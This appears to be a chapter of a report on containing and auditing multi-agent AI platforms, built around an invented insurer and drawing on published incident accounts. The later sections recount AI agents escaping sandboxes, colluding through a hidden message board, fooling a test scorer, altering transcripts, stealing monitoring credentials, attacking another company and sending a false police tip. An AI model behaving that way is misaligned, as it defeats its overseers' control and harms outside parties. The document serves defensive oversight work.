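Adversarial search, like the search for counterexamples, partly addresses the problem of unforeseen faults. Reid and colleagues consider it better than many runs under normal conditions for finding rare failures. The search program may combine faults in ways the testers would not have tried, but it can use only the types of disturbance they gave it. Because it looks for failures, its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in service.

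Another answer is to deploy in stages. Reid and colleagues describe four: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the operator should find out why before going further. If the assessor queried 8% of amounts in tests but only 2% in the pilot, on similar claims, the insurer would have reason to doubt the test results, whether the cause was suspicion or something else. Agreement would be less informative, because a model might be equally cautious in both stages, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems.

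Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. If no run failed, this would give zero, so the insurer should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. With 54 clean runs and a factor of three, the result is about 16%. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the tests were, so more runs of the same tests would not justify reducing it.

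Monitoring in service can catch behaviour that no test included, but only after it has begun. Testers can then add each new fault to the test matrix. But someone has to choose what to monitor. The check on amounts, for example, would miss letters that promise cover the policy excludes.

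## Incident exercises for the people who run the platform

In an incident exercise, the people who run the platform respond to a simulated or deliberately caused incident. They practice giving the stop order, which a script gives at 10:22 in the fault-injection tests. In a real incident, a person has to give it, perhaps before anyone knows what is wrong and without being able to reach the manager who usually decides.

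In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) distinguish tests, which measure whether a system works, from exercises, which check whether a plan works when people have to follow it. The guide is 20 years old, but NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) still refers readers to it and rates learning from tests and exercises as a high priority.

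### Discussions, drills and live exercises

In a tabletop exercise, staff meet for two to eight hours to discuss how they would respond to an incident described by a facilitator. Grance and colleagues prefer a short scenario, because people given a long one often spend their time picking it apart. At the insurer, a tabletop might reveal that the reviewer and the shift manager each expect the other to pause the document reader. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends deciding before any incident what staff can isolate without breaking production and what would be lost by doing nothing. A discussion can show that staff understand the plan and agree on it, but it provides no evidence that the stop works or that anyone can carry it out in time.

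In a functional exercise, staff do their actual jobs in a simulated environment for a few hours to several days. Controllers in a separate room follow a timed list of events and send staff prepared messages, called injects. Simulators play outsiders such as a supplier, and data collectors watch and take notes. The insurer could run the exercise on a copy of its platform with a separate token allowance. This kind of exercise can test whether staff learn of a fault in time and stop the right agents. It also shows whether the healthy agents keep working, though only on the copy.

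A live exercise disrupts the production system itself. Grance and colleagues' definition of an exercise excludes this, so the best guidance comes from companies that have run live exercises.

### Google's live exercises

According to *Google DiRT*, Google engineers started the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own 2012 account, describes an annual event lasting several days in which staff break live systems and keep key people from helping with the repair.

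One year Google simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting its headquarters. The system that tracked approvals switched to another site as planned, but all the approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change the list of approvers. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that the outage had affected. When staff first had to use the emergency communications plan, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. At the next drill more than 100 people did, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

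These exercises have also caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Google therefore has a mixed team of specialists review every test, requires a plan for reversing it, and staffs a command centre that can step in. A service can be excused if it would certainly fail, since the test would teach nothing new, but not because its owners are sure it would pass.

The insurer shouldn't send false amounts through its live platform, where a failed exercise would cause real overpayments. It could pause the document-reading agent for 15 minutes on a quiet morning, have staff read the documents instead, and see whether real payments and renewals continue. This would test whether the other agents keep working under real conditions, but not whether anyone notices a wrong amount.

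### Exercises involving AI

Most published exercises involving AI are discussions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led two, with companies and other governments. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they explored how organisations should share information and work together after an AI security incident. The first lasted four hours and simulated an incident in an AI-enabled system, and the second tested a draft playbook for such cooperation. The blogger josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, found the exercise valuable but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem, and wanted to know which information each party lacked. Exercises in cooperation between organisations provide little evidence of whether one of them can stop a single agent.

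Other scenarios come closer. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a script in which a customer-support agent changes 19 customers' records using a login that should have expired. The team has to act before knowing whether the agent malfunctioned, a customer tricked it or an outsider stole its login. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company's teams discuss and work through a range of possible scenarios. None of these accounts includes results, and as of early December 2026 no organisation appears to have published results from an exercise on a multi-agent platform.

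NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends drills for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. A sub-agent that keeps working after a stop command might meet the definition, but one that misreads a repair bill probably would not. An insurer that rehearsed only control incidents could therefore be unprepared for its most likely fault.

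### A worked exercise

In this invented exercise, the insurer replays old claims and a full queue of renewals on a copy of its platform, with a test bank account. Staff know an exercise will happen this month, but not when. The shift manager knows the timing and, as part of the exercise, doesn't answer the phone.

| Time | What happens | Expected decision | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Controllers start the fault: amounts ten times too high, and endless retries | None yet | None |
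| 10:05 | An alert reports refused calls from the reader. The "model provider", played by a simulator, reports slow service | Reviewer checks the reader's output as well as its token use | Reviewer opens a claim document by 10:12 |
| 10:12 | A second alert reports high amounts. A colleague blames last night's hail | Reviewer compares several amounts with their documents | Reviewer identifies the fault by 10:20 |
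| 10:20 | The shift manager does not answer | Reviewer calls the deputy | By 10:22, deputy pauses the reader, holds the 23 claims read since 10:00 and stops letters |
| 10:23 | The software reports that the reader has stopped, but a sub-agent keeps running. It changes a correct claim, due at 10:29, from $600 to $6,000 | Staff leave all payments blocked, revoke the sub-agent's login and check what it changed | Sub-agent's last call is no later than 10:28, and the altered claim joins the 23 on hold |
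| 10:25 | The head of renewals asks for renewals to continue | Deputy checks that they use nothing from the reader or its sub-agent, then agrees | Renewals stay at 40 a minute |
| 10:28 | Six correct payments are due or overdue | Staff release them | At most three are more than two minutes late |
| 10:30 | The first of the 23 wrong payments would leave | The holds stay in place | No wrong payment or letter leaves all morning |
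| 10:35 | New claims keep arriving | Claims staff read the documents themselves | They keep pace with one claim a minute |
| 11:30 | Controllers supply a repaired reader and two copies of the letter writer's memory, saved at 9:59 and 10:10 | Staff test the reader on known claims and restore the 9:59 copy | No wrong amount reappears by 12:00 |

The sub-agent is the hardest part of the exercise. A team that trusts the software's report would release the seven payments due by 10:29, one of which would now be wrong. The request from the head of renewals puts pressure on the deputy, although the right answer here is yes. A later exercise should have the sub-agent write to the renewals agent's files, so that the right answer is no, because otherwise staff may learn to agree without checking.

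The exercise ends at noon, or earlier if the team has met every objective. Grance and colleagues make the exercise director responsible for ending it immediately if a real emergency occurs. The insurer should also stop at once if a message or payment from the exercise reaches a real customer, or if the live platform slows down. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means "this is real".

Reid and colleagues use an internal claims pipeline as their example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent, but the insurer does not control its bank or model provider. NIST recommends including relevant suppliers in incident planning and response, so in a later exercise the insurer should call the bank's and model provider's real emergency contacts instead of a simulator.

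### What to measure

The insurer needs to define each measure before the exercise, including when timing starts and stops. The table gives invented results for the exercise and for a repeat seven weeks later.

| Measure | Definition | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | From the fault until somebody states that the amounts are wrong | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to decide | From then until somebody with authority orders the stop | No order; automatic hold at 10:22 | 4 minutes |
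| Time to confirm the stop | From the order or automatic hold until the last call by the reader or its sub-agents | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wrong actions released | Payments and letters with wrong amounts | 5 letters | None |
| Healthy work lost | Correct payments more than two minutes late, and any drop in renewals | 6 payments | 3 payments |
| Manual working | Claims that staff read correctly in an hour, out of 60 arriving | 41 | 58 |
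| Clean restoration | Wrong amounts left in any memory, queue or cache after the restart | 2 | None |

In the first run the deputy answered at 10:20, but she could not issue a stop from her login. Two minutes later the platform applied its default, which paused the reader and held all the reader's unpaid claims. The sub-agent ran until 10:34, but no wrong payment went out because the hold was at the payment gateway. However, nobody had included letters in the default. The letter for the altered claim went out at 10:29, and four more followed before staff blocked further letters.

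In a discussion, people can easily overestimate how much work they could do by hand. If each document takes one person four minutes, four people can only just keep up with new claims. By 10:35, another 36 claims are waiting: the 23 that were misread, the one that was altered, and 12 that arrived after the reader stopped. A fifth person would need almost two and a half hours to clear them.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The insurer therefore has to search for wrong amounts after the restart, as it did in the first run, when it found two.

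### A credible record

An exercise is more convincing evidence if nobody could have adjusted it afterwards. The insurer should fix the scenario, the expected decisions and the pass criteria beforehand, and give a dated copy to somebody outside the team. Grance and colleagues recommend a form that lists when each inject was due and when the controllers sent it. Without that record, a reader could not tell whether a late decision was the reviewer's fault or followed a late alert.

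The record also needs system logs and observers' notes. A log can show when the reviewer opened a document, but only an observer can note when she said the amount was wrong. NIST advises protecting the integrity of incident records and limiting access to them, and the same precautions make sense for exercise records.

Each failure then needs an owner, a deadline for the fix and a repeat of the exercise. *Weathering the Unexpected* points out that tests are almost worthless if nobody fixes the problems they reveal. The insurer's list might look like this.

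| Failure found on 12 May (invented example) | Evidence | Owner and deadline | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy's login could not stop the reader | Observer's note at 10:20; refused command in the access log | Security manager, 19 May | Deputy stopped the reader on 30 June |
| Automatic hold did not cover letters | Five wrong letters in the test mailbox | Platform manager, 26 May | Not tested on 30 June; no wrong letters in a separate run on 2 July |
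| Staff restored the 10:10 copy of the letter writer's memory | Two wrong amounts found after the restart | Platform manager, 26 May | Staff restored a copy from before the fault |

The 30 June exercise confirmed only two of the three repairs. It did not test the second repair, the automatic hold, because the deputy gave her order in time and the hold never took effect. The controllers tested it in a separate run on 2 July by making sure that nobody answered.

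### Why a clean exercise is weak evidence

People perform better when they know an exercise is coming. Grance and colleagues advise inviting participants as early as possible, which is sensible for training but makes response times look better than they would be on an ordinary day. Google has shut down clusters of servers and whole offices without notice, but it did so during a company-wide event, when the right people were immediately available. That may not be true overnight on a public holiday.

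Familiarity has a similar effect. The reviewer in the example recognised the fault two minutes sooner in the repeat, perhaps only because she remembered the first exercise. A repeat should therefore recreate the condition that caused the failure, such as the absent manager, but change the fault. For example, the reader agent might attach correct amounts to the wrong claims, which a check for unusually high amounts would miss.

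Exercises are also few, because each takes up a morning for a dozen people, while an automated fault campaign can run hundreds of times. By the formula used for fault-injection runs, four exercises without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%, and twelve with a rate of up to 22%. Even those limits are too low, since the insurer would probably use the same few staff each time. A failure is much more informative, as one exercise was enough to prove that the deputy's login did not work.

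An exercise may also find nothing because it was too easy. In the early years of Google's programme, teams wrote safe tests that caused no disruption, and the organisers realised that some were not very useful. The insurer can check for this by planting a known defect in its plan, such as an old phone number for the deputy. If nobody has reported the wrong number by the end of the exercise, the team probably never used that part of the plan, and the exercise provides no evidence that that part works.

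## Keeping the records accurate and current

Anyone who did not see the exercise, the budget tests or the 10:22 stop, such as an auditor or a new head of claims, has to judge them from the records. Those records may be wrong or incomplete. Even an accurate and complete record may describe a platform that the insurer has since changed.

### Who writes the record

An agent should not write the record of its own actions. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes a coding agent that fixes a flaw, writes the tests for its fix, summarises the results and certifies that they are good enough. Even if the records look tidy, all the evidence for the fix comes from the agent that made it. Dykstra also recommends keeping the logging settings out of the agent's control.

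On AIRLOCK's platform, the supervising program on each computer writes the log. When one agent delegates a task to another, the program checks the permission, writes the entry and queues the task in a single step, so no task can exist without an entry. For outside actions, the gateway writes the entry before sending the command. If the computer crashes in between, the log contains a command that never took effect, which is easier to discover than a command that nobody logged. The log's accuracy depends on the supervising program and the operating system beneath it, which Zhan and colleagues assume to be trustworthy. An agent that took control of the computer could write anything in the log.

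### Completeness, identity and order

A record has to include every action that the claim covers. To show that no wrong payment went out, the insurer needs an entry for every payment but not for every draft letter. Explaining how a wrong payment happened requires much more detailed records. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs, along with the context it was working from. Even with these records, investigators may find that no single agent was at fault, as with the $3,000 trip whose bookings were each valid but together exceeded the budget. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such a failure only to the agents as a group.

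Each entry should also identify one running copy of an agent, as in the budget records, and be traceable to a person responsible for it. According to Reid and colleagues, this tracing can fail when agents share a login, when one agent serves several people without recording whom each task was for, or when nobody has connected the agent's identity to an owner.

Clocks on different computers disagree, so sorting entries by time is risky. If the clock on the assessor's computer is three seconds slow, the log may show the assessor using an amount before the reader has produced it. AIRLOCK keeps each computer's entries in order but does not merge them into one exact sequence. It gives each version of a piece of data an identifier calculated from its content, so an investigator can match what one agent produced with what another used. Times still matter for deciding whether an agent used data before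 or after it became tainted. On the claims platform, a clock that was a minute slow would date the first misread claim to 9:59, among the correct ones, and the platform might pay it.

### A hash chain in three entries

Engineers often protect a log against later changes with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text that has the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

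h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

The table applies this to the 10:22 stop, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Entry (invented example) | Fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:22:05, shift manager pauses the reader and holds 23 claims | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2. 10:22:20, payment gateway confirms 23 holds | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b94a |
| 3. 10:22:35, last model call by the reader | Entry 3 and b94a | 20f6 |

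Suppose somebody later changes 10:22:05 to 10:20:05 to make the response look faster. The first entry will no longer produce 7c1e, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. But someone who can write to the log could quickly recalculate all three fingerprints to hide the change. The insurer should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor already holds 20f6, a rewritten chain will end in a different value.

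The chain does not prove that an entry was true. If the gateway reported 23 holds but applied only 22, the chain preserves the false report. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. If the shift manager first tried to stop the reader at 10:15 and failed, a log that begins at 10:22 will still pass every check. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, presents hash chains as proof that nobody has inserted or deleted anything, but that is true only of entries that reached the chain. Somebody could also remove the newest entries without detection, unless an outsider holds a fingerprint that covers them.

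There is no agreed format for such logs. Sharif has proposed a hash-chained format for AI agents, partly because vendors' formats differ too much for an auditor to compare them. It is still a draft, last revised in August 2026.

Write-once storage also protects the records. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends it for logs needed to show compliance. It suggests keeping those logs for one to seven years, but everyday operational logs for only 30 to 90 days. The shorter period could be too short for the insurer. If the reader added $100 to each bill, months might pass before anyone noticed, and by then the platform would have deleted the entries that showed where the error began.

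### Checking the log against another source

The best way to check a log is to compare it with an independent record. After their 161 trials with real lamps, Zhan and colleagues compared AIRLOCK's log with the history kept by Home Assistant, the home-automation software that controlled the lamps. Each of the 1,870 lamp changes matched a command in the gateway's log, with a median lag of 0.77 seconds. They also found that none of the 704 lamp commands the gateway had held reached a lamp.

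The first comparison would expose actions missing from the log, and the second would expose holds that were logged but not enforced. The two records were not fully independent, because the gateway sent its commands through Home Assistant. The audit also covered only lamps, although the agents posted announcements too. And if a held command to switch on a lamp had gone through when the lamp was already on, the history might not have shown it.

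The insurer can do the same with its bank statement. From 10:00 to 10:52 on the day of the fault, the statement should list 30 payments, one for each claim read between 9:30 and 9:59, and none for the 23 held claims. A 31st payment would mean that money had left by a route the log does not cover. A perfect match wouldn't show that the amounts were right, since the bank pays whatever amounts the platform submits. To check those, staff would have to compare at least a sample of payments with the original documents.

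### Which log to rely on

An operator may keep several logs of the same events, and an investigator needs to know which one to trust. This question arose after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts from agents involved in the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of these transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as METR could see. The figure is not a rate for agents in general. OpenAI's own technical report states that none of the attempts at tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

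Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one METR received, or if the two organisations counted different things as alterations. Evidence that one log is reliable does not show that another is. The insurer should name the log behind each claim, list the programs and people that can write to it, and give investigators that log rather than a convenient copy. Its alarms should also use a protected log. If the check on amounts read a file that the document reader could edit, an audit of the gateway's log would provide no evidence that the check worked.

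### When evidence expires

Changes to the platform can make accurate evidence irrelevant. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* proposed that evidence does not transfer between deployments, and it counts a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment. It tried this principle on 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The agent broke one of its 20 rules, which forbade restoring a line whose contract had ended, in 30 of the 32 runs where that rule applied. A gate in front of the agent's tools would have refused all 30 requests. The paper therefore accepts that a version with the gate would obey this rule, provided every request passes through the gate and the agent's history is intact.

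But that version is a new deployment, so the paper has no evidence that it would obey the other 19 rules, including seven that the original agent never broke. Treating it as new is strict but sensible, because an agent may try something else after a refusal. Nobody has seen what this one would try, because the paper's tests only replayed old requests and did not let the agent continue after a refusal.

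Taken literally, the rule would void all the insurer's evidence whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake in a prompt. A more workable approach is to record what each result depends on and discard only the results that a change could affect. The insurer has to judge which results those are, and may be wrong.

| Change (invented example) | Evidence it voids | Evidence that should survive |
|---|---|---|
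| New model version in the document reader | How often it misreads amounts, how many of its errors the check catches, and the normal token use behind its limit | Gateway refuses calls above the limit and blocks held payments |
| New prompt for the assessor | How often it queries a wrong amount | Tests of separate memory stores and logins |
| New tool: a web browser for the payment agent | Every result that assumes money leaves only through the gateway, including the stop tests | Test of the reader's token limit |
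| New permission: the reader may write anywhere in the shared folder | Tests of that folder, and the map of which agents use whose output | Tests of stores that the reader still cannot reach |
| New agent: a fraud checker | Test that all the agents fit within a million tokens a minute, and the list of shared channels | Planted-error results for the check on amounts |
| New connection: the renewals agent reads past claims when setting premiums | The claim that renewals need nothing from the reader, and the exercise in which staff let renewals continue | Test of the reader's token limit |

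The new connection is the easiest change to miss, because all six agents may otherwise stay the same. A customer whose $840 repair appears as $8,400 might then get a higher premium, and "no" might be the right answer if the head of renewals asked the 10:25 question again in the next incident.

Staff changes matter too. An exercise in May is weak evidence about a deputy who started in September.

Repeating the 299 clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% takes about 12 days on one test copy of the platform. If the insurer adopted a new model version every month as soon as it came out, it would spend 12 days of each month without a current result. It could keep the old version until the tests finish, or use four test copies and cut the wait to about three days. Neither option helps if the provider changes the model without notice. To catch such a change, the insurer could run a fixed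 set of old claims every day and look for a sudden change in the answers.

### Tracking claims through change

Dykstra proposes recording the assumptions behind a security claim as separate records, so that when the system changes, the organisation can go straight to the claims affected. An auditor would test this by making a harmless change, such as altering a prompt or removing a data source, and measuring how long the organisation takes to recognise which claims no longer hold. Dykstra calls this delay invalidation latency. If the insurer widened the reader's permissions on the 1st and did not notice the effect on its claims until its review on the 29th, it would have relied on void evidence for four weeks.

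Dykstra would also reduce an agent's authority when the evidence about it weakens. After a model change, for example, the insurer could require a person to approve every payment above $2,000 until the new tests finish. The proposal is still conceptual, and Dykstra acknowledges that the mechanisms for detecting outdated evidence are largely unspecified.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* automates more of the process. Each safety claim becomes a small file that software can read, containing the property, the measurement method, the result, the test conditions and a fingerprint of the exact model or dataset tested. If the model changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. Before each release, software checks the claims against a policy and blocks the release if one falls short. Zhao built a prototype and tried it in one case study, on a system that answers questions using retrieved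 documents.

The insurer can fingerprint only files that it holds, so it can't fingerprint a model that runs on a provider's computers, which is how many companies use language models. Combining claims about separate models is harder still. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. That rule would not be cautious for containment, because agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together. The insurer would have to test the whole platform and attach the result to the full combination of agents, prompts and permissions.

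### Logging duties in law and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. This requirement has been postponed along with the Act's other high-risk obligations, and now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which probably do not include paying repair claims. Sharif's draft still gives the original date of 2 August 2026, although it was last revised after the postponement took effect.

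VDE, a German technical association, describes a standard that would help providers of high-risk systems comply. The standard calls for logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and whenever a person intervenes. On the claims platform, such interventions would include the shift manager's stop order. AgentLair says logs must be kept for at least six months. It adds that Article 12 does not explicitly require protection against tampering, but argues that other articles imply it.

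AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) explains that it is voluntary and combines technical testing with accredited audits. Logging is therefore mandatory only for organisations that choose to follow the standard, perhaps because a customer or an insurer asks for it. According to myctrl.tools, which reproduces the requirement, these organisations must record enough of the system's activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, to support an investigation. They must also control access to the logs and set how long to keep them. AIUC-1's *Accountability*, a summary of the standard, also lists storage that reveals tampering.

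For this requirement, myctrl.tools lists typical evidence that includes screenshots of the logging code or settings, and it gives a frequency of every 12 months. A screenshot can show that logging was switched on on the day it was taken, but not that every payment has an entry. If the insurer changed a model every month, an annual check would cover only one of the year's twelve versions.

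## What real incidents show about containment

Tests and exercises cover only the faults their designers chose to include. Published incidents also cover unplanned faults, and they show how long real organisations took to notice and respond. Few of them involve several agents that share resources. Two that do are the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the AI Village agents' search for an invented contact list.

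| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI Village, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What boundary did the operator claim? | Each agent worked alone, cut off from other agents and the internet | None, since the agents shared a chat and folders by design |
| What crossed it? | Messages, files and login details, then an attack on another company | A false belief |
| Who noticed, and when? | Some OpenAI staff saw signs from 26 May, but the company linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July | People watching the agents, while the search was still going on |
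| Who stopped it? | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July | A person, after four days |
| What other work was lost? | A shared service failed on 4 July, and the later shutdown restricted other research | More than eight hours of every agent's time |

### Warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to other agents or the internet. But the agents installed software through one internal service with the same login, and some began leaving notes for one another there. The insurer's inventory of shared channels is meant to reveal this kind of connection.

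METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Of the 533 agents METR counted on the board during the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

Agents had been communicating in this way since May, and OpenAI's account describes several warnings that could have led to an earlier response. On 26 May, two weeks after the first message, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through the software service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the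 agents brought the service down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it.

OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' logins and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. The repair had closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents could still leave text where other agents would find it. Revoking one shared login without checking what else the agents share would be a similar mistake on the insurer's platform.

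The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had not noticed the board for weeks. According to the company's fuller account, published later in August, some staff did know about the board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. Even a reliable detector does not help if its finding goes no further than someone who considers it harmless.

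### From the alert to the shutdowns

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only after an alert about something else.

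| Time (UTC) | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face, informs the company, blocks ExploitGym and restricts network access for its research workloads |
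| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the family of internal models involved has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the same family and shut it down |

The agents obtained the secrets in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop. In the last entry, staff found a remaining model six days after they had reported a complete shutdown, which resembles the cancelled tasks in Khan's tests that kept working.

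OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or the availability of its products. This is weak evidence that healthy agents kept working, because the products were separate from the research environment where the fault occurred. Within that environment, OpenAI at first denied outside network access to every workload, including those unrelated to the attack, and it says little about how much work this interrupted.

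### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's main security lesson is that preventing, detecting and limiting an attack each require several overlapping, independent controls, none of which should be considered fully reliable. The stolen monitoring credentials show why independence matters, since an agent that escapes its sandbox may also gain a way to interfere with monitoring. OpenAI also warns against relying on a one-time check, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to create a security gap. It plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to find such gaps.

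OpenAI has also changed its response rules. It now monitors the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. The most serious alerts go to staff on call around the clock, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, much like the insurer's default hold. Unauthorised coordination between agents can trigger escalation, and a new protocol will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

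Under the 30-minute rule, the alert of 19 July would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The same limits would be too slow for the insurer. Even if a monitor spotted the tenfold error at 10:00, staff might not hear of it until 10:30 or pause the payments until 11:00, and about 30 wrong payments would have gone out by then.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June responders understood that agents were exchanging messages and still let the run continue. The requirement to pause unless staff can rule out a real problem addresses that decision more directly than faster detection does.

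### What outsiders could check

Most of this account of detection and response comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help validate its key findings. METR's investigation was independent of that work, but it was limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, mostly about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the response, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs.

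Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than planned, because OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI also supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That was too much to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. They found these agents often unreliable and could check only part of the agents' work. They could not run the other model, which was responsible for most of the attack, so they could not test how it would behave under different conditions.

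OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Critics objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that METR depends on the company's goodwill for access to future incidents. METR acknowledges some of this pressure. It stands by its findings, but says it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

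Another criticism concerns what companies consider too sensitive to show. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and chief scientist at the policy research organisation AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. She sees no reason why AI companies could not provide similar access. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents.

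An auditor of the insurer's platform would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the insurer let the auditor examine only what the document reader did between 10:00 and 10:22, the auditor could explain the wrong amounts but not judge whether the stop worked.

### When people notice but cannot correct the fault

In the AI Village, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list, and all four spent time searching for it. People noticed the fault while it was still doing damage, but the search continued. The AI Village team estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on it, or about four days of work, since the agents ran for only two hours each weekday at the time.

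AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-summarised project log that may contain errors, mentions people correcting the agents about the list on day 63. On day 73 an organiser had to correct the agents again, this time about sign-ups they thought they had lost. He explained that one agent had probably invented the sign-ups and that all of them had then saved the mistake in memory.

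A correction in the chat only added another message, and the agents could still use their saved notes and the empty file with the list's name. To contain the fault, someone would have had to remove those records or stop the agents from using them. Similarly, the insurer holds payments at the gateway instead of telling the payment agent that the amounts are wrong, because the hold works whether or not the agent accepts the correction.

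Reid and colleagues suggest that a readable log of changes to the chat and shared files would have drawn attention to a file with no source. A label showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped the agents tell it apart from a real list. They do not consider either measure a complete solution. The group already used models from different companies, and the false belief spread anyway. The operators eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. The fault delayed the work, but the group still held its event, with 23 people.

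### Months without an alarm

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure shows how long a harmful action can go unnoticed, but it concerns individual agents, so it cannot show whether other agents kept working. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July, during a test on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation, so the police filter limited the harm before Anthropic knew about the tip.

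Agents linked to OpenAI also took over a German wiki and used it to share tactics. OpenAI had agreed to spend an extra 20% on computing for new safety monitoring, but The Next Web pointed out that this monitoring had not uncovered the case.

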